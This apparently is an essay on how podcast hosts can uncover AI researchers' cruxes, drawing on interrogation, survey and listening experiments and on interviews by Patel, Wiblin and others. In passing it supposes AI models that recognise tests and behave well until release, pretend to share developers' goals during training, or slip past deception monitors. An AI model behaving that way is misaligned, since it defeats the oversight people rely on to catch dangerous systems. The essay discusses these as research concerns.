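An interviewer can find a crux that nobody thought to put on a questionnaire, but only if the guest says something the interviewer didn't expect. It isn't obvious that preparation helps with this. A host who has read all of a guest's work can skip what the guest has said before and ask about the rest. But that host also arrives with a theory of what the guest believes, and may spend the interview getting the guest to agree with it. Patel reads for a week or two before an interview and Filan builds his questions from the guest's papers, but neither has compared the results with those of unprepared interviews. The most relevant experiments involve police informants, people selling used iPods, and surgeons.

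### Showing the guest what the host already knows

Hanns Scharff questioned captured Allied fighter pilots for the German air force in the Second World War. He noticed that prisoners tried to say little and to work out what he was after, but that they saw no point in withholding what he already knew. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, breaks his method into five tactics. He was friendly, he didn't press for answers, and he often opened with a detailed story that showed how much he knew. He made claims for prisoners to confirm or deny, and when he heard something new, he treated it as old or unimportant.

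The opening story is the most useful part for a podcast host, because someone who wants to seem cooperative has to add something to what the interviewer has already said.

May (2017), in *Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects*, tested the technique on 93 people who played informants telephoning the police. Each knew 24 facts about a group. They needed help from the police but sympathised with the group, so they had reasons both to talk and to hold back. The interviewer already knew 12 of the facts, and either recited them first, as Scharff would have, or just asked questions. The informants who heard the facts first revealed more new ones and underestimated how much they had revealed. Luke (2020), in *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, found the same pattern across the experiments published by then.

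The Scharff technique doesn't always draw out more new information. When police officers questioned 74 students playing half-willing informants, those trained in the technique collected about as much new information as those who weren't. In another experiment, informants who faced direct questions mentioned an average of 2.18 things the interviewer already knew, compared with 1.08 under the Scharff technique. Halving the repetition would help a podcast host a lot even if the guest revealed nothing extra, because it would leave time for other questions. Wiblin and Harris had the same aim when they put a guest's standard talk at the start of an episode.

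A host should show this knowledge without announcing it. In two further experiments with 60 people each, May compared interviewers who said they already had most of the important information with interviewers who simply began reciting it. The announcement made informants look for gaps in the interviewer's knowledge, and they believed the interviewer knew less.

Showing all the evidence at the start can also backfire, because suspects can build a story around it. May had 88 people commit a mock crime and then claim to be innocent. Some interviewers disclosed their evidence first, while others asked about it first and then pointed out where the suspect's story didn't fit. The second approach produced more new information, but only when the interviewer was non-judgemental about the discrepancies. The effect was small. According to *Interviewing Suspects in Denial*, the journal version of this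 study, the choice of method explained about 8% of the variation in how much the suspects revealed.

An honest guest can similarly just agree with a host's theory. When Wiblin suggested to Nanda that deception might be hidden in the part of a model nobody understands, Nanda only had to say "Yeah". So a host can probably safely recite what the guest has said in public, but not offer a guess at the reason behind it.

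Most of Scharff's other tactics shouldn't carry over to these interviews. He tried to keep prisoners from realising which facts mattered, but researchers need to know which answers matter so they can think harder about them. Some researchers resemble May's informants. *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews* describes people who weigh the benefits of cooperating against the risks of what they reveal, as an AI company employee with secrets to keep would. But using the whole technique on such a guest would mean tricking them into saying more than they realise.

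### Asking as if there were a problem

A prepared host also knows which weaknesses to ask about. Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, compared three ways of asking about a fact someone would rather not mention. In one experiment, people earned 5% of the price for selling a used iPod that had twice frozen and lost all its music. The supposed buyer asked either "What can you tell me about it?", "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" or "What problems does it have?"

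In another experiment, people playing hiring managers met a candidate and expected a bonus if the candidate accepted the job. The managers knew that junior staff were still complaining of abuse after a lawsuit. A third experiment asked people online about their bad habits at work, such as taking a sick day when they weren't ill. The table gives the share who admitted the problem.

| Who answered | General question | Question presuming no problem | Question presuming a problem |
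|---|---|---|---|
| 900 people asked about their habits at work | 0% | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| 101 people playing hiring managers | 12.1% | 39.4% | 100% |
| 219 people selling an iPod | 8.1% | 61.1% | 89.0% |

The sellers thought that a buyer who asked what problems the iPod had was more knowledgeable and more assertive, which partly explained the difference in their honesty. Of the sellers asked the general question, 93% mentioned something good about the iPod. The hiring managers who hid the complaints rated themselves about as honest as those who admitted them, presumably because they felt they had answered the question. A researcher could likewise answer a vague question with a sales pitch and feel honest.

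For a researcher who has built a tool that reads a model's reasoning for signs of deception, the three phrasings would be:

- General: "What can you tell me about your tool?"
- Presuming no problem: "Your tool doesn't miss deceptive models, does it?"
- Presuming a problem: "What kinds of deception does your tool miss?"

The difference would probably be much smaller for researchers than it was for the iPod sellers. The sellers had money at stake, while researchers often list their work's limitations in their papers and get credit for candour. Every seller and hiring manager had a problem to admit, so those two experiments couldn't show whether the third phrasing makes people confess to problems that don't exist. Minson and colleagues didn't try a neutral question such as "Does it have any problems?", which might have worked just as well.

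In their fourth experiment, they asked people about playing online games at work, which few people do. A question that presumed people did it drew almost no more admissions than a general question (1.9% against 1.0%), and people rated the interviewer as less warm and competent (3.77 on average against 4.85). Preparation helps a host avoid such wrong guesses by showing which problems are likely. The first piece of advice in Yip and Schweitzer's *How to Phrase Your Questions When You Need Honest Answers* (2025) is to do one's homework. They had studied insurance fraud investigators, who talked to witnesses and searched databases before questioning a claimant.

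A host may avoid such questions out of politeness, as Wiblin partly did when he worried about how hard to push. In research by Einav Hart and colleagues, most people wouldn't ask someone a sensitive question even for money (Medical Xpress, 2023). Those who did expected to seem rude, but they made no worse an impression than people who asked harmless questions.

For finding cruxes, a safer version is "Which step of your argument are you least sure of?" Practically every argument has a weak step, so the guest doesn't need to invent one. Rein volunteered something similar when he told Filan which of his three reasons was the sketchiest.

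### Getting at what experts leave out

According to *Verbal Lie Detection*, even honest interviewees leave things out because they misjudge how much the interviewer wants to hear, aren't motivated to say it, or can't recall it. They say more after hearing an example of a very detailed account than after being told to give as many details as possible. Experts also have trouble describing what they do because practice has made much of it automatic.

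*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much three experts omitted when they taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. The researchers compared the teaching with a full list of steps they had drawn up with three other surgeons. The experts left out 71% of the knowledge a student needed, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They were trying to teach, so they had no reason to hide anything. When the researchers interviewed them about the same operation, they described 44% of the steps unaided and 66% with prompting.

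The prompting came from *cognitive task analysis*, a family of methods for identifying the thinking a skilled task requires. The best-established of these is the *critical decision method*. The expert recalls one difficult incident, and the interviewer spends up to two hours exploring it (Militello, 2026, *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*). Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor used the method with fire commanders and paramedics, and also with design engineers and computer programmers, whose work is closer to AI research.

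In the critical decision method, the expert first tells the whole story. The interviewer then puts the events in order, including what the expert noticed and thought at each point. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from an American health agency, recommends this step for the older method on which this one builds. Next, the interviewer picks the important moments and asks what the expert saw, how they interpreted it and what they did. In a related method that Militello helped to develop, the interviewer also asks where a less experienced person would go wrong. Researchers who interviewed nurses with the critical decision method learned things that were missing from the nurses' training materials, and other nurses judged the findings accurate.

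Greenblatt's claim that machine learning rewards steady tinkering more than deep ideas would have been a good subject for this. Patel could have asked him to describe one project where tinkering had worked, including what he tried first, what he expected to happen, and when he realised he didn't need a cleverer idea. Listeners would then have heard some of the experience behind the claim, which he introduced with "My sense is". Nanda's story about his own mistaken paper showed the experience behind his distrust of interpretability results.

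These findings should carry over to researchers better than those about informants and sellers, because the surgeons wanted to be understood. But the study covered only three experts, and their accounts still left out a third of the steps after prompting. Nobody has a complete list of the steps in judging AI risk, so an interviewer can't check a researcher's account against one. No one has lived through an AI catastrophe either, so the interviewer has to ask about a related experience, such as the last experiment that changed the researcher's estimate. Surgeons also find out whether their patients survive, while someone who forecasts catastrophe gets no such correction. The method could therefore reveal what a researcher's 30% estimate rests on without giving much reason to trust the estimate.

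It may also require less preparation than Patel's approach. Militello says interviewers can spend weeks learning about a field beforehand, but a shortcut takes 20 minutes or less. The expert breaks the task into three to six steps and says which need difficult thinking. After a six-hour workshop, psychology graduate students used methods like these to get relevant and accurate information from firefighters and naval technicians.

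### Guests who have answered everything before

A simpler, practical argument for preparation is that a host who hasn't listened to a guest's earlier interviews will ask obvious questions the guest has already answered many times. Joe Walker, an Australian podcaster, goes further than Patel to avoid this. In *Behind the Scenes of My Interview Research Process*, he told the researcher Andy Matuschak that he spent about 200 hours preparing for Nassim Taleb, who writes about probability and risk. About half of that time went to learning probability with a tutor and attending Taleb's own course. To decide what to concentrate on, Walker asks what the guest has "not spoken about much before". As he reads, he also looks for reasons that the questions he is most excited about are bad.

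Matuschak, an earlier guest of Walker's, remembered being asked about something obscure he had said years before. He concluded that Walker had prepared well, and began to try harder himself. This is one friend's recollection, but it suggests that preparation can affect how hard a guest thinks as well as which questions they get.

Preparation seems to matter less for people who haven't been interviewed much. Walker was ashamed of how little he had prepared for Katalin Karikó, a biochemist whose field he felt he didn't understand, and he fell back on asking about her life. Matuschak loved the episode, partly because nobody had heard a long interview with Karikó before. If that holds for AI, an interviewer needs to prepare far more for the head of a famous company than for a researcher nobody has asked about their views.

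Walker's worst moment came when he asked Stephen Wolfram a physics question he didn't understand himself, and Wolfram reacted with disdain. Walker now has a rule against asking such questions. The best reason for the rule, which Matuschak gave, is that a host can't follow up an answer he doesn't understand. Patel had the same trouble when Yudkowsky brought up logical decision theory. Walker admits, though, that much of what he learns in preparation never proves useful in the interview.

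### What preparation can spoil

A knowledgeable host takes many things for granted, and people can adopt an assumption from a question they are asked. Minson and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed people a video of a car on a country road. She asked some of them how fast the car was going when it passed the barn, though the video showed no barn. A week later, these people were more likely than the others to remember seeing one.

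Researchers could misremember their own reasons in the same way. A host who has read a lot about timelines might ask researcher B, "How much of your optimism comes from expecting slow progress?" B may give a thoughtful answer even if B's estimate of the chance of catastrophe hardly depends on timelines. Listeners would then wrongly believe that timelines are a crux for B, and B might come to believe it too.

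An open question can prevent this if the host asks it before suggesting anything. It also lets the guest raise a problem that the host hasn't heard of. The people asking about iPods and staff complaints didn't need that, because the experimenters had told them what to ask. Asking the open question first may lose little information. May tried it both before and after the interviewer's claims and found no difference in the total amount of new information.

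Preparation also teaches a host the field's jargon, which can hide disagreements. Militello and her colleagues removed scientific jargon from their standard questions so that people in any occupation could answer them. Walker dislikes asking guests to define their terms, and before interviewing the political scientist Francis Fukuyama he put up signs on his desk that read "NO SEMANTICS" and "CONCRETISE". Avoiding semantics is doubtful advice for AI risk, since Filan learned something important by asking what Albanie meant by a paradigm. But asking for concrete examples would often work as well as asking for definitions. Two researchers who both say that models might be "deceptive" may discover that they mean different things when a host asks each for an example.

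Finally, a host with a long list of good questions may be reluctant to depart from it. Walker had 50 minutes with the economist Larry Summers, and his unsorted questions alone filled several screens. No known study has measured how often prepared questions replace follow-ups, but a missed follow-up can clearly lose useful information. In his interview with Shah, Wiblin changed the subject right after Shah's most revealing concession. Preparation doesn't have to prevent follow-ups, though. Matuschak thought Walker's work on Taleb showed most clearly in his improvised replies.

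## Whether stating the strongest opposing case helps

A well-prepared host can present the strongest case against a guest's view, and the guest's answer may show what the view depends on. But people use *steelmanning* to mean several techniques, and each brings out something different. Suppose researcher B, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, tells a host that companies will catch dangerous models by testing them before release. The table gives four ways the host could reply.

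| What the host does | What the host might say | What it should bring out |
|---|---|---|
| Steelmans an absent opponent | "Your critics think a model could recognise a test and behave well until its release. What's your answer?" | The premise on which B and the critics part |
| Steelmans B | "Isn't there a better argument, that monitoring would catch a model even if it fooled the tests?" | Whether B's conclusion has better support than B gave it |
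| Restates B's view until B accepts it | "So you think tests would catch nearly every dangerous model. Have I got that right?" | What B believes |
| Plays devil's advocate | "I say the tests are just for show. Prove me wrong." | How B defends the claim under attack |

Steelmanning an absent opponent is the most direct way to look for a double crux. Real people hold the opposing view, so B has to explain which part of it is wrong. A devil's advocate argues for a claim without believing it, and perhaps without knowing anyone who does. That lets a host challenge an assumption B's whole field shares, but B can easily dismiss the challenge, as Yudkowsky did when Patel suggested that AI might keep people in a zoo.

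Stating the strongest case for B's view would help listeners who want to know whether catastrophe is unlikely. It could mislead those who want to know why B thinks so, because B might agree with whatever reason the host offers, as Nanda did when Wiblin suggested one to him. Restating B's view keeps the host from attacking something B doesn't believe, though it doesn't show whether B is right.

### Bensinger's objection

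In a 2022 LessWrong post, *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger argued against making a habit of steelmanning, though he considers it useful for brainstorming. He wrote that what a person believes is a factual question, but steelmanning tempts people to treat it as a game in which everyone deserves a credible view. They swap the person's belief for one they like better, which makes it harder to understand what the person says and does.

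Bensinger would rather people tried to pass the *Ideological Turing Test*. The economist Bryan Caplan named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. To pass, someone must state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its supporters do. Bensinger doesn't mind if the person taking the test can't imitate the supporters' jargon, as long as they get the beliefs and reasoning right.

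He quotes two people who dislike being steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that improved versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky thinks a steelman usually turns out weaker than the original. He does allow telling someone that you reject their reason for a claim but will grant the claim for a different reason, then asking whether that's enough to move on. The other person may answer that the original reason matters for a later conclusion.

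A good interview question would be whether B cares which method would catch a dangerous model, tests or monitoring. If B doesn't care, B's faith in tests isn't a crux. If B does, the host has learned that something else depends on the tests.

Zack Davis replied to Bensinger in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). Davis usually cares more about the world than about what other people believe about it. He couldn't pass an Ideological Turing Test for believers in extrasensory perception, and is content with that. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass one for his views, because fewer would then point out his mistakes. When someone makes a flawed criticism, Davis repairs it and answers the repaired version, much as a programmer accepts a colleague's suggestion with a few changes. If he only refuted the original, he might miss a real problem with his ideas.

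That's a sensible way to learn about AI risk, but an interviewer looking for cruxes wants to learn about the guest. Davis himself asks people to repeat his view in their own words when he suspects they are distorting it. A commenter on his post suggested steelmanning positions rather than people, which a host can do by presenting a better argument without attributing it to the guest. Absent opponents need the same care, because if the host invents an argument for them, the guest may refute it without addressing the real disagreement.

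Sticking to a person's exact words can waste time too. In the comments on *ITT-passing and civility are good*, one reader described spending over an hour defending compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if everything has a cause, to a religious person. The religious person finally said the reader had to be right in some sense, since people have free will even though God knows the future, and that the objection had mainly been to the wording. The reader thought he would have saved most of the hour if he had tried earlier to translate his view into religious terms.

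Restating a speaker's view only helps if the speaker can reject the restatement. Another commenter imagined Alice telling Bob that it's raining. Bob tries so hard to be charitable that he decides she means some sort of precipitation, possibly from the sky, and asks her to express herself more clearly.

Hosts can also be too charitable to famous guests. *Strawmen, steelmen, and mithrilmen*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises people who can't make sense of a smart person's view to ask for an explanation before deferring. Wiblin would have benefited from this advice with Bankman-Fried, whose argument for taking risks he extended instead of questioning.

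### What Patel and Sutton missed

In September 2025, Patel interviewed Richard Sutton, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning. Sutton thinks large language models are a dead end. They talked mostly about how to build AI, not about its dangers, but few interviews show as clearly that two people can name a crux and still talk past each other. In his notes on the episode, *Richard Sutton*, Patel wrote that he had tried to represent the view that language models could be a foundation for learning from experience. Patel holds a version of that view himself.

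Less than three minutes into the interview, Patel proposed a crux. He said that imitating human writing gives language models reasonable first guesses about how to solve problems, so they get some answers right, and developers can use those successes to train them further. Sutton disagreed, saying that a first guess has to be a guess about something, and that a language model has no goal that would make one answer better than another.

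Patel and Sutton then spent a few minutes on whether language models have goals. Patel suggested that predicting the next word is one, and Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." A reader of *On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Richard Sutton* later raised a better objection. Sutton defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, but the reader pointed out that the goals needn't be the system's own, since an intelligent servant can pursue someone else's.

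After eleven minutes Patel tried again, asking why researchers couldn't start with language models and add learning from experience. This time Sutton conceded that starting with human knowledge didn't have to be bad, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He guessed that researchers become psychologically locked into the approach, and that people with more scalable methods then overtake them.

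This was a different argument from the one about goals. If language models can't contain real knowledge, they are useless as a starting point. But if the problem is only that researchers become too attached to them, a company willing to change course could still succeed by starting with them. Patel could have asked Sutton which argument he relied on, or what he would expect to see if language models were a good place to start. Instead he asked what the scalable method was, and the two were soon arguing about whether babies imitate their mothers.

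In October Patel published an essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, in which he says he now understands Sutton much better. He begins with the strongest case for Sutton's view. In this view, most of the computing power used for a language model goes into running it for users, and the model learns nothing from that. The model learns from human data, which is hard to get more of and teaches it what a person would say next rather than what would happen if it acted. A system that learned continually wouldn't need a separate training phase and would make today's methods obsolete.

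Patel then dismisses the argument over whether language models have a true model of the world, which he considers mostly semantic. He asks instead whether imitating people can help a model learn from what actually happens. He thinks it can, because reinforcement learning has produced models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it couldn't have done without starting from human text. He also grants that a method that starts from nothing will probably work better in the end. That leaves a narrower crux, whether human data is a useful first step towards AGI or a trap.

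The most relevant evidence is the history of two Go programs. AlphaGo learned from human games first, while AlphaZero started from scratch and became even better. Patel points out that AlphaGo was still superhuman. Both programs had come up 48 minutes into the interview, when Patel asked about AI research after AGI. Sutton said that AlphaZero was an improvement because it didn't use human knowledge, Patel said "Right", and neither of them connected this with their earlier dispute.

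The essay states the crux better than it states Sutton's view. Its steelman leaves out a claim he kept returning to, that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence". It also leaves out his worry that researchers could get locked into relying on human data. Patel compares human data to fossil fuels, which people needed to get from water wheels to solar panels, but economies can also get stuck on fossil fuels.

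Patel centres the steelman on continual learning, which he later jokes is his hobby horse. The emphasis is fair, because Sutton raised the subject in the interview and, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, has since cofounded a company to build agents that learn continuously. Still, Patel gave the most space to the part of Sutton's view that he already found convincing, which is the danger Bensinger describes. He apologised in the essay for any misunderstandings, but he could have sent Sutton a draft and asked what was wrong with it. Sutton has since told Sequoia Capital that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is more than he seemed to concede in the interview with Patel. A host could now ask him whether language models would help anyone build the other three quarters.

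Patel did try to paraphrase Sutton once during the interview, on why today's models generalise badly to new situations. Sutton cut him off and finished the thought himself. Patel then said that they might mean different things by generalisation. Sutton explained that he calls it good only when several solutions fit what a model has seen and the model picks a good one. With that definition, Patel could offer a relevant counterexample: coding agents choose among many workable designs and increasingly choose ones programmers like. Sutton answered that nothing in the training method causes this, and that people tinker until it happens. The exchange took them from confusion about a word to a disagreement someone could investigate in under four minutes.

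### Rohin Shah answers both sides

Shah has spent years trying to understand both the people who expect AI to destroy humanity and those who think the danger is overblown. In the 2023 interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked him to respond to each group.

Shah doubted that AI would take control of everything at one moment. Wiblin asked what he would say to listeners who think humans could lose their power extremely quickly. Shah said this could happen if AI were misaligned, but that if AI did what people wanted, people wouldn't have to hand over all their decisions at once. Wiblin suggested that the opposing view was left over from a time when researchers expected to program an AI's goals explicitly.

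Wiblin's explanation of the view would have failed an Ideological Turing Test, because it reduced the view to an outdated mistake. Shah didn't think people who hold the view would explain it that way. He offered an argument they would probably recognise, which is that any sufficiently intelligent system with a goal will seek resources, whether someone programmed the goal or the system learned it from examples.

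Shah then said it seemed coherent to him that an AI might gather resources simply to help humans do what they want, and that he didn't really understand why other people found this less coherent. This may well be a crux between Shah and the pessimists, but Wiblin, who prefers not to press a disagreement, went on to the next misconception. He could have asked Shah to guess what the pessimists would say.

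Shah also disagrees with most machine learning researchers, who distrust arguments that don't come with experiments. He gave one such argument that he thinks should persuade them. An AI that wants what its developers want and one that only pretends to would behave the same way in training, so training would reward both. Shah said researchers often find no flaw in this and go back to what they were doing. He thought they had learned to respond this way because clever theories about neural networks have so often failed to predict experimental results.

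Wiblin compared the sceptics to biologists who see no danger in making pathogens more harmful in the laboratory, because no pandemic is known to have started that way. He partly defended the biologists, saying that it's usually sensible not to worry about things that have never happened. Shah was less sympathetic, and said that people in this position should at least be able to name some evidence that would change their minds and could arrive before the catastrophe. This might be an experiment on mice for pathogens, or a simulated world in which an AI takes power from characters who stand in for humans. Shah wanted to create that AI demonstration, but he was guessing at what would persuade the sceptics and wished they would tell him.

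Wiblin's defence of people who weren't there drew out a standard of evidence that Shah thinks both sides could use. The defence worked even though Wiblin didn't fully believe it and had already admitted that it fails when the possible harm is enormous.

Wiblin also asked Shah for the most powerful argument against the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a pause in giant AI experiments. This meant arguing against his own side, since Shah broadly favoured slowing AI progress worldwide if someone could enforce it. Shah said that better hardware and algorithms might keep bringing dangerous AI closer during a pause. Safety researchers would then lose time with the models just after GPT-4 without gaining any time before the dangerous ones.

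Whether that's true matters a great deal to people who share Shah's worries. But Wiblin had asked for the best argument, not the one opponents make. People who opposed the letter because they thought the risk was imaginary wouldn't recognise this argument as theirs.

Restating worked better here than it had with Sutton, because Shah let Wiblin finish and then corrected him. For instance, Wiblin asked whether an AI can get better at everything just by becoming more intelligent, or has to learn each subject separately. Shah said both kinds of improvement help and the question is which helps more. Developers might gain one percentage point from better general reasoning and 20 from specialised training. Shah's correction turned a question that invited people to take sides into one that researchers could answer by measurement.

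### What good listening does to the speaker

Psychologists count accurate paraphrasing as part of high-quality listening, along with attention and a non-judgemental attitude. *Listening and attitude change*, a review by DeMarree, Chang and colleagues (2023), describes how researchers usually test the effects of such listening. A participant talks about some topic for perhaps ten minutes to a research assistant, who listens either very well or moderately well, depending on random assignment. In some experiments the listener is another participant, and the researchers distract some of these listeners. The listener doesn't try to persuade the speaker of anything.

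Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro (2017) reported four such laboratory experiments in *I Am Aware of My Inconsistencies but Can Tolerate Them*. Speakers with a good listener acknowledged more mixed feelings (both positive and negative reactions to the topic), took less extreme positions, and were less likely to feel torn by their contradictions. The researchers' explanation is that people defend themselves less when they are less anxious about how they come across. In the fourth experiment, listening had a larger effect on mixed feelings in people who were already socially anxious or ambivalent. It might therefore help a nervous first-time guest more than someone like Sutton, who told Patel that he is content to be out of step with his field for decades.

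This is some of the best experimental support for Wiblin's belief in safe conversations. A guest who admits to reasons against their own view has partly said what would change it. But hosts argue with their guests, unlike the listeners in these experiments.

*Listening to understand* (Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreements, which are closer to an interview. Its four experiments, one with a video scenario and three with live conversations, compared poor, moderate and good listening among Jewish and Muslim participants in Israel. Good listening again led speakers to less extreme positions, and speakers felt their views were closer to the listener's. But the experiments had no natural back-and-forth, so they can't show whether a host can listen well and argue in the same conversation. DeMarree and colleagues suggest that people who expect someone to try to persuade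 them may see good listening as a tactic and feel threatened by it. Nearly all the research also concerns conversations between two people, while a podcast guest is talking to an audience as well.

The main findings have held up in further studies. DeMarree and colleagues cite research that found the same mixed feelings and milder positions when a structured activity was used to produce good listening. *The Listener Sets the Tone* (2018) reports five more experiments, in which speakers with a good listener became clearer about what their attitude was but no surer that it was correct. In *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides*, Moin (2025) took the idea outside the laboratory and trained people from several countries who held opposing attitudes. The participants reported more insight into themselves and then some change in their attitudes, though this study gives weaker evidence about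 the cause. Itzchakov helped run most of the experiments, so replications by unconnected researchers would be valuable.

Good listening is also hard to produce on demand. In a large collaborative study, *The effects of listening on speaker and listener*, some listeners watched a training video before a conversation about the speaker's character strengths. Speakers noticed a small improvement (Cohen's *d* = 0.38). If ratings in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, the average speaker with a trained listener rated the listening higher than about 65% of the comparison group did. But when two observers rated 130 of the recorded conversations, they found no significant difference. A host who replays an interview may therefore be a poor judge of how well the guest felt heard.

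A guest who sounds less certain after an hour with a good listener may have uncovered real doubts, or may just want to seem reasonable to a host they have come to like. The host can try to find out which by asking how much each doubt matters to the guest's conclusion.

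## Whether numbers and concrete scenarios reveal the disagreement

A doubt that a guest admits to may lower their estimate by one percentage point or by thirty, and the quickest way to find out is to ask for a number. Two researchers can both call an AI catastrophe a serious possibility when one means 2% and the other means 40%. With figures, a host can compare the researchers' views with each other, with what each said three years ago, and with how each behaves. If a guest gives a date with the figure, later events may show how good the estimate was.

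Someone describing a scenario has to say what happens first, who does it and how long it takes, and sooner or later reaches a step that they can't explain or the listener doesn't believe. Daniel Kokotajlo ran into this when he wrote a story about the next few years of AI in 2021. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he told Patel that he "chickened out" when the story reached 2027 and AI was starting to automate AI research. He deleted the last chapter because he was so unsure of it. He tried again with *AI 2027*, which the blogger Scott Alexander helped him write. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander hoped that the scenario would at least "get people talking specifics about why they disagree".

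### Amodei's forecast and Anthropic's spending

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to become "a country of geniuses in a data center". It would match or surpass Nobel Prize winners intellectually and could use the same software as people who do digital work. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked him why he thought this was one year away and not ten.

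Amodei put 90% on it happening within ten years and explained the other 10%. He gave half of that to disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. He gave the other half to the possibility that training on tasks with checkable results might never fully teach AI to do tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Patel had discussed this question of transfer with several other guests, but Amodei quantified his doubt at about five percentage points.

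Amodei's 90% was less exact than it sounded. Half an hour later he described his confidence in the same ten-year forecast as "99%, 95%". Going from 90% to 99% cuts the chance of being wrong from 10% to 1%, so he was probably using all these figures to mean "nearly certain". His shorter forecast, which he called a hunch, was about 50/50 that the geniuses would arrive within one to two years, or perhaps one to three.

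Patel wanted more than a date because he and Amodei had once accepted the same prediction while imagining different consequences. Three years earlier, Amodei had predicted AI that would be hard to tell from an educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had come true but was unsatisfied, because he had assumed that such a system could do much of the work in offices. This time he asked about his own video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. He wanted to know when he would be as happy with an AI that had worked for him for six months. Amodei first talked about how well models can operate a computer, and answered one to three years only after Patel asked again.

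Patel then compared the forecast with Anthropic's actions. He said that if Amodei believed the forecast, Amodei should want the biggest data centre he could get, because the geniuses' work would be worth trillions of dollars. Yet Amodei had been advertising Anthropic's restraint.

Amodei replied that Anthropic's annual revenue had grown about tenfold each year, to roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that rate it would reach about $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But data centres take a year or two to build, so he had to decide how much computing power to buy long before he knew the revenue. The table covers the hypothetical case in which he had agreed to pay $1 trillion a year for computing power from the end of 2027. The last two rows apply his examples of what could go wrong to the starting figure of $10 billion.

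| What happens to revenue | Revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| It grows tenfold a year | $1,000 billion | None |
| It falls slightly behind | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| It grows fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold growth comes a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said that even with $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company from bankruptcy. He was very confident that the technology would arrive within a few years, but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. Trillions in revenue might follow one, two or even five years later, though he doubted it would take five.

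Patel's question showed that Amodei doubted the speed of revenue more than the speed of AI, which wasn't clear from the forecast alone. But he was also cautious because AI might arrive later. When Patel pointed out that a competitor might buy a trillion dollars' worth, Amodei asked what would happen if the geniuses came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, and said that Anthropic would go bankrupt then too. His own forecast easily allows for a one-year delay.

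This also makes Anthropic's spending poor evidence that Amodei privately expects AI to take longer than he says. Buying too little would cost the company some profit, while buying too much could destroy it, so someone who believed exactly what he said would hold back as well. Comparisons with other companies don't help much. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, compared Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American data centres with the $200 billion that Amazon planned to spend in 2026 alone, but Amazon has a huge business to fall back on if AI disappoints.

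Patel partly got round this by changing the date. Even on Amodei's longest forecast, he said, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of computing power by 2029. Amodei answered for the whole industry, which he expected to build 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and roughly triple that amount each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that comes to $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Patel noticed that this didn't answer his question about Anthropic and made his own estimate for the company, about $100 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. Amodei said the numbers were too small but wouldn't give the right ones, as is normal for an executive.

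Patel suggested that Amodei's outlook was compatible with waiting ten years for AI to produce trillions of dollars of value. "That's just not my view," Amodei said, and he described the slowest timeline he found plausible. Revenue across the industry would reach the low hundreds of billions by 2028, the "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive that year, and revenue would pass a trillion by 2030. Anyone can check this forecast against what happens, and Amodei gave it only because Patel kept telling him what his position seemed to imply.

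The two men still disagreed about whether a country of geniuses would have to wait for customers. Amodei described large companies where lawyers and security staff must approve any new tool before thousands of programmers can use it. Patel thought AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, since it can read all of a company's documents in minutes. He said the geniuses could start their own companies if established ones didn't want them. This is a good candidate for a double crux, because Amodei would lose his main reason for not buying more if he came to agree, and Patel would no longer find Anthropic's caution odd if he changed his mind.

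Zvi Mowshowitz sided with Amodei on this point because he thinks even expert users miss much of what current models can do. He also accepted that a company growing tenfold a year can go bankrupt by overextending. But he noted that Anthropic could survive a bad guess if it could resell the computing power at a good price, and that it might not have found anyone willing to sell or finance trillions of dollars' worth. He still thought that Amodei sounded more confident than his business decisions justified, and that the effects Amodei predicts are too modest for the abilities he predicts.

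Patel and Amodei talked at length about when powerful AI might arrive and how Anthropic would pay for it, but Mowshowitz also noticed that they hardly touched on alignment. Patel could have used the same method there, by asking Amodei for the probability that AI escapes human control and then what Anthropic would do differently if that probability were ten times lower.

### Going through AI 2027

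Alexander and Kokotajlo talked to Patel in April 2025, on the day they published their scenario. In it, AI companies first build agents that are superhuman programmers, then agents that can do all of AI research, and then superintelligence. They estimated how much each stage would speed up AI research, and guessed that progress on algorithms would be five times as fast with the superhuman programmers and 25 times as fast with the agents that can do all of the research.

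Patel doubted that adding researchers would help so much. He said that only 20 or 30 people at a leading company work on the core of training a new model, and that companies don't behave as if more people would transform their progress. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario already assumed steeply diminishing returns from extra researchers. Most of the speedup came from AI that thinks faster and chooses experiments better. The objection would have been a good one against a vaguer forecast, but Kokotajlo could show that he had already allowed for it.

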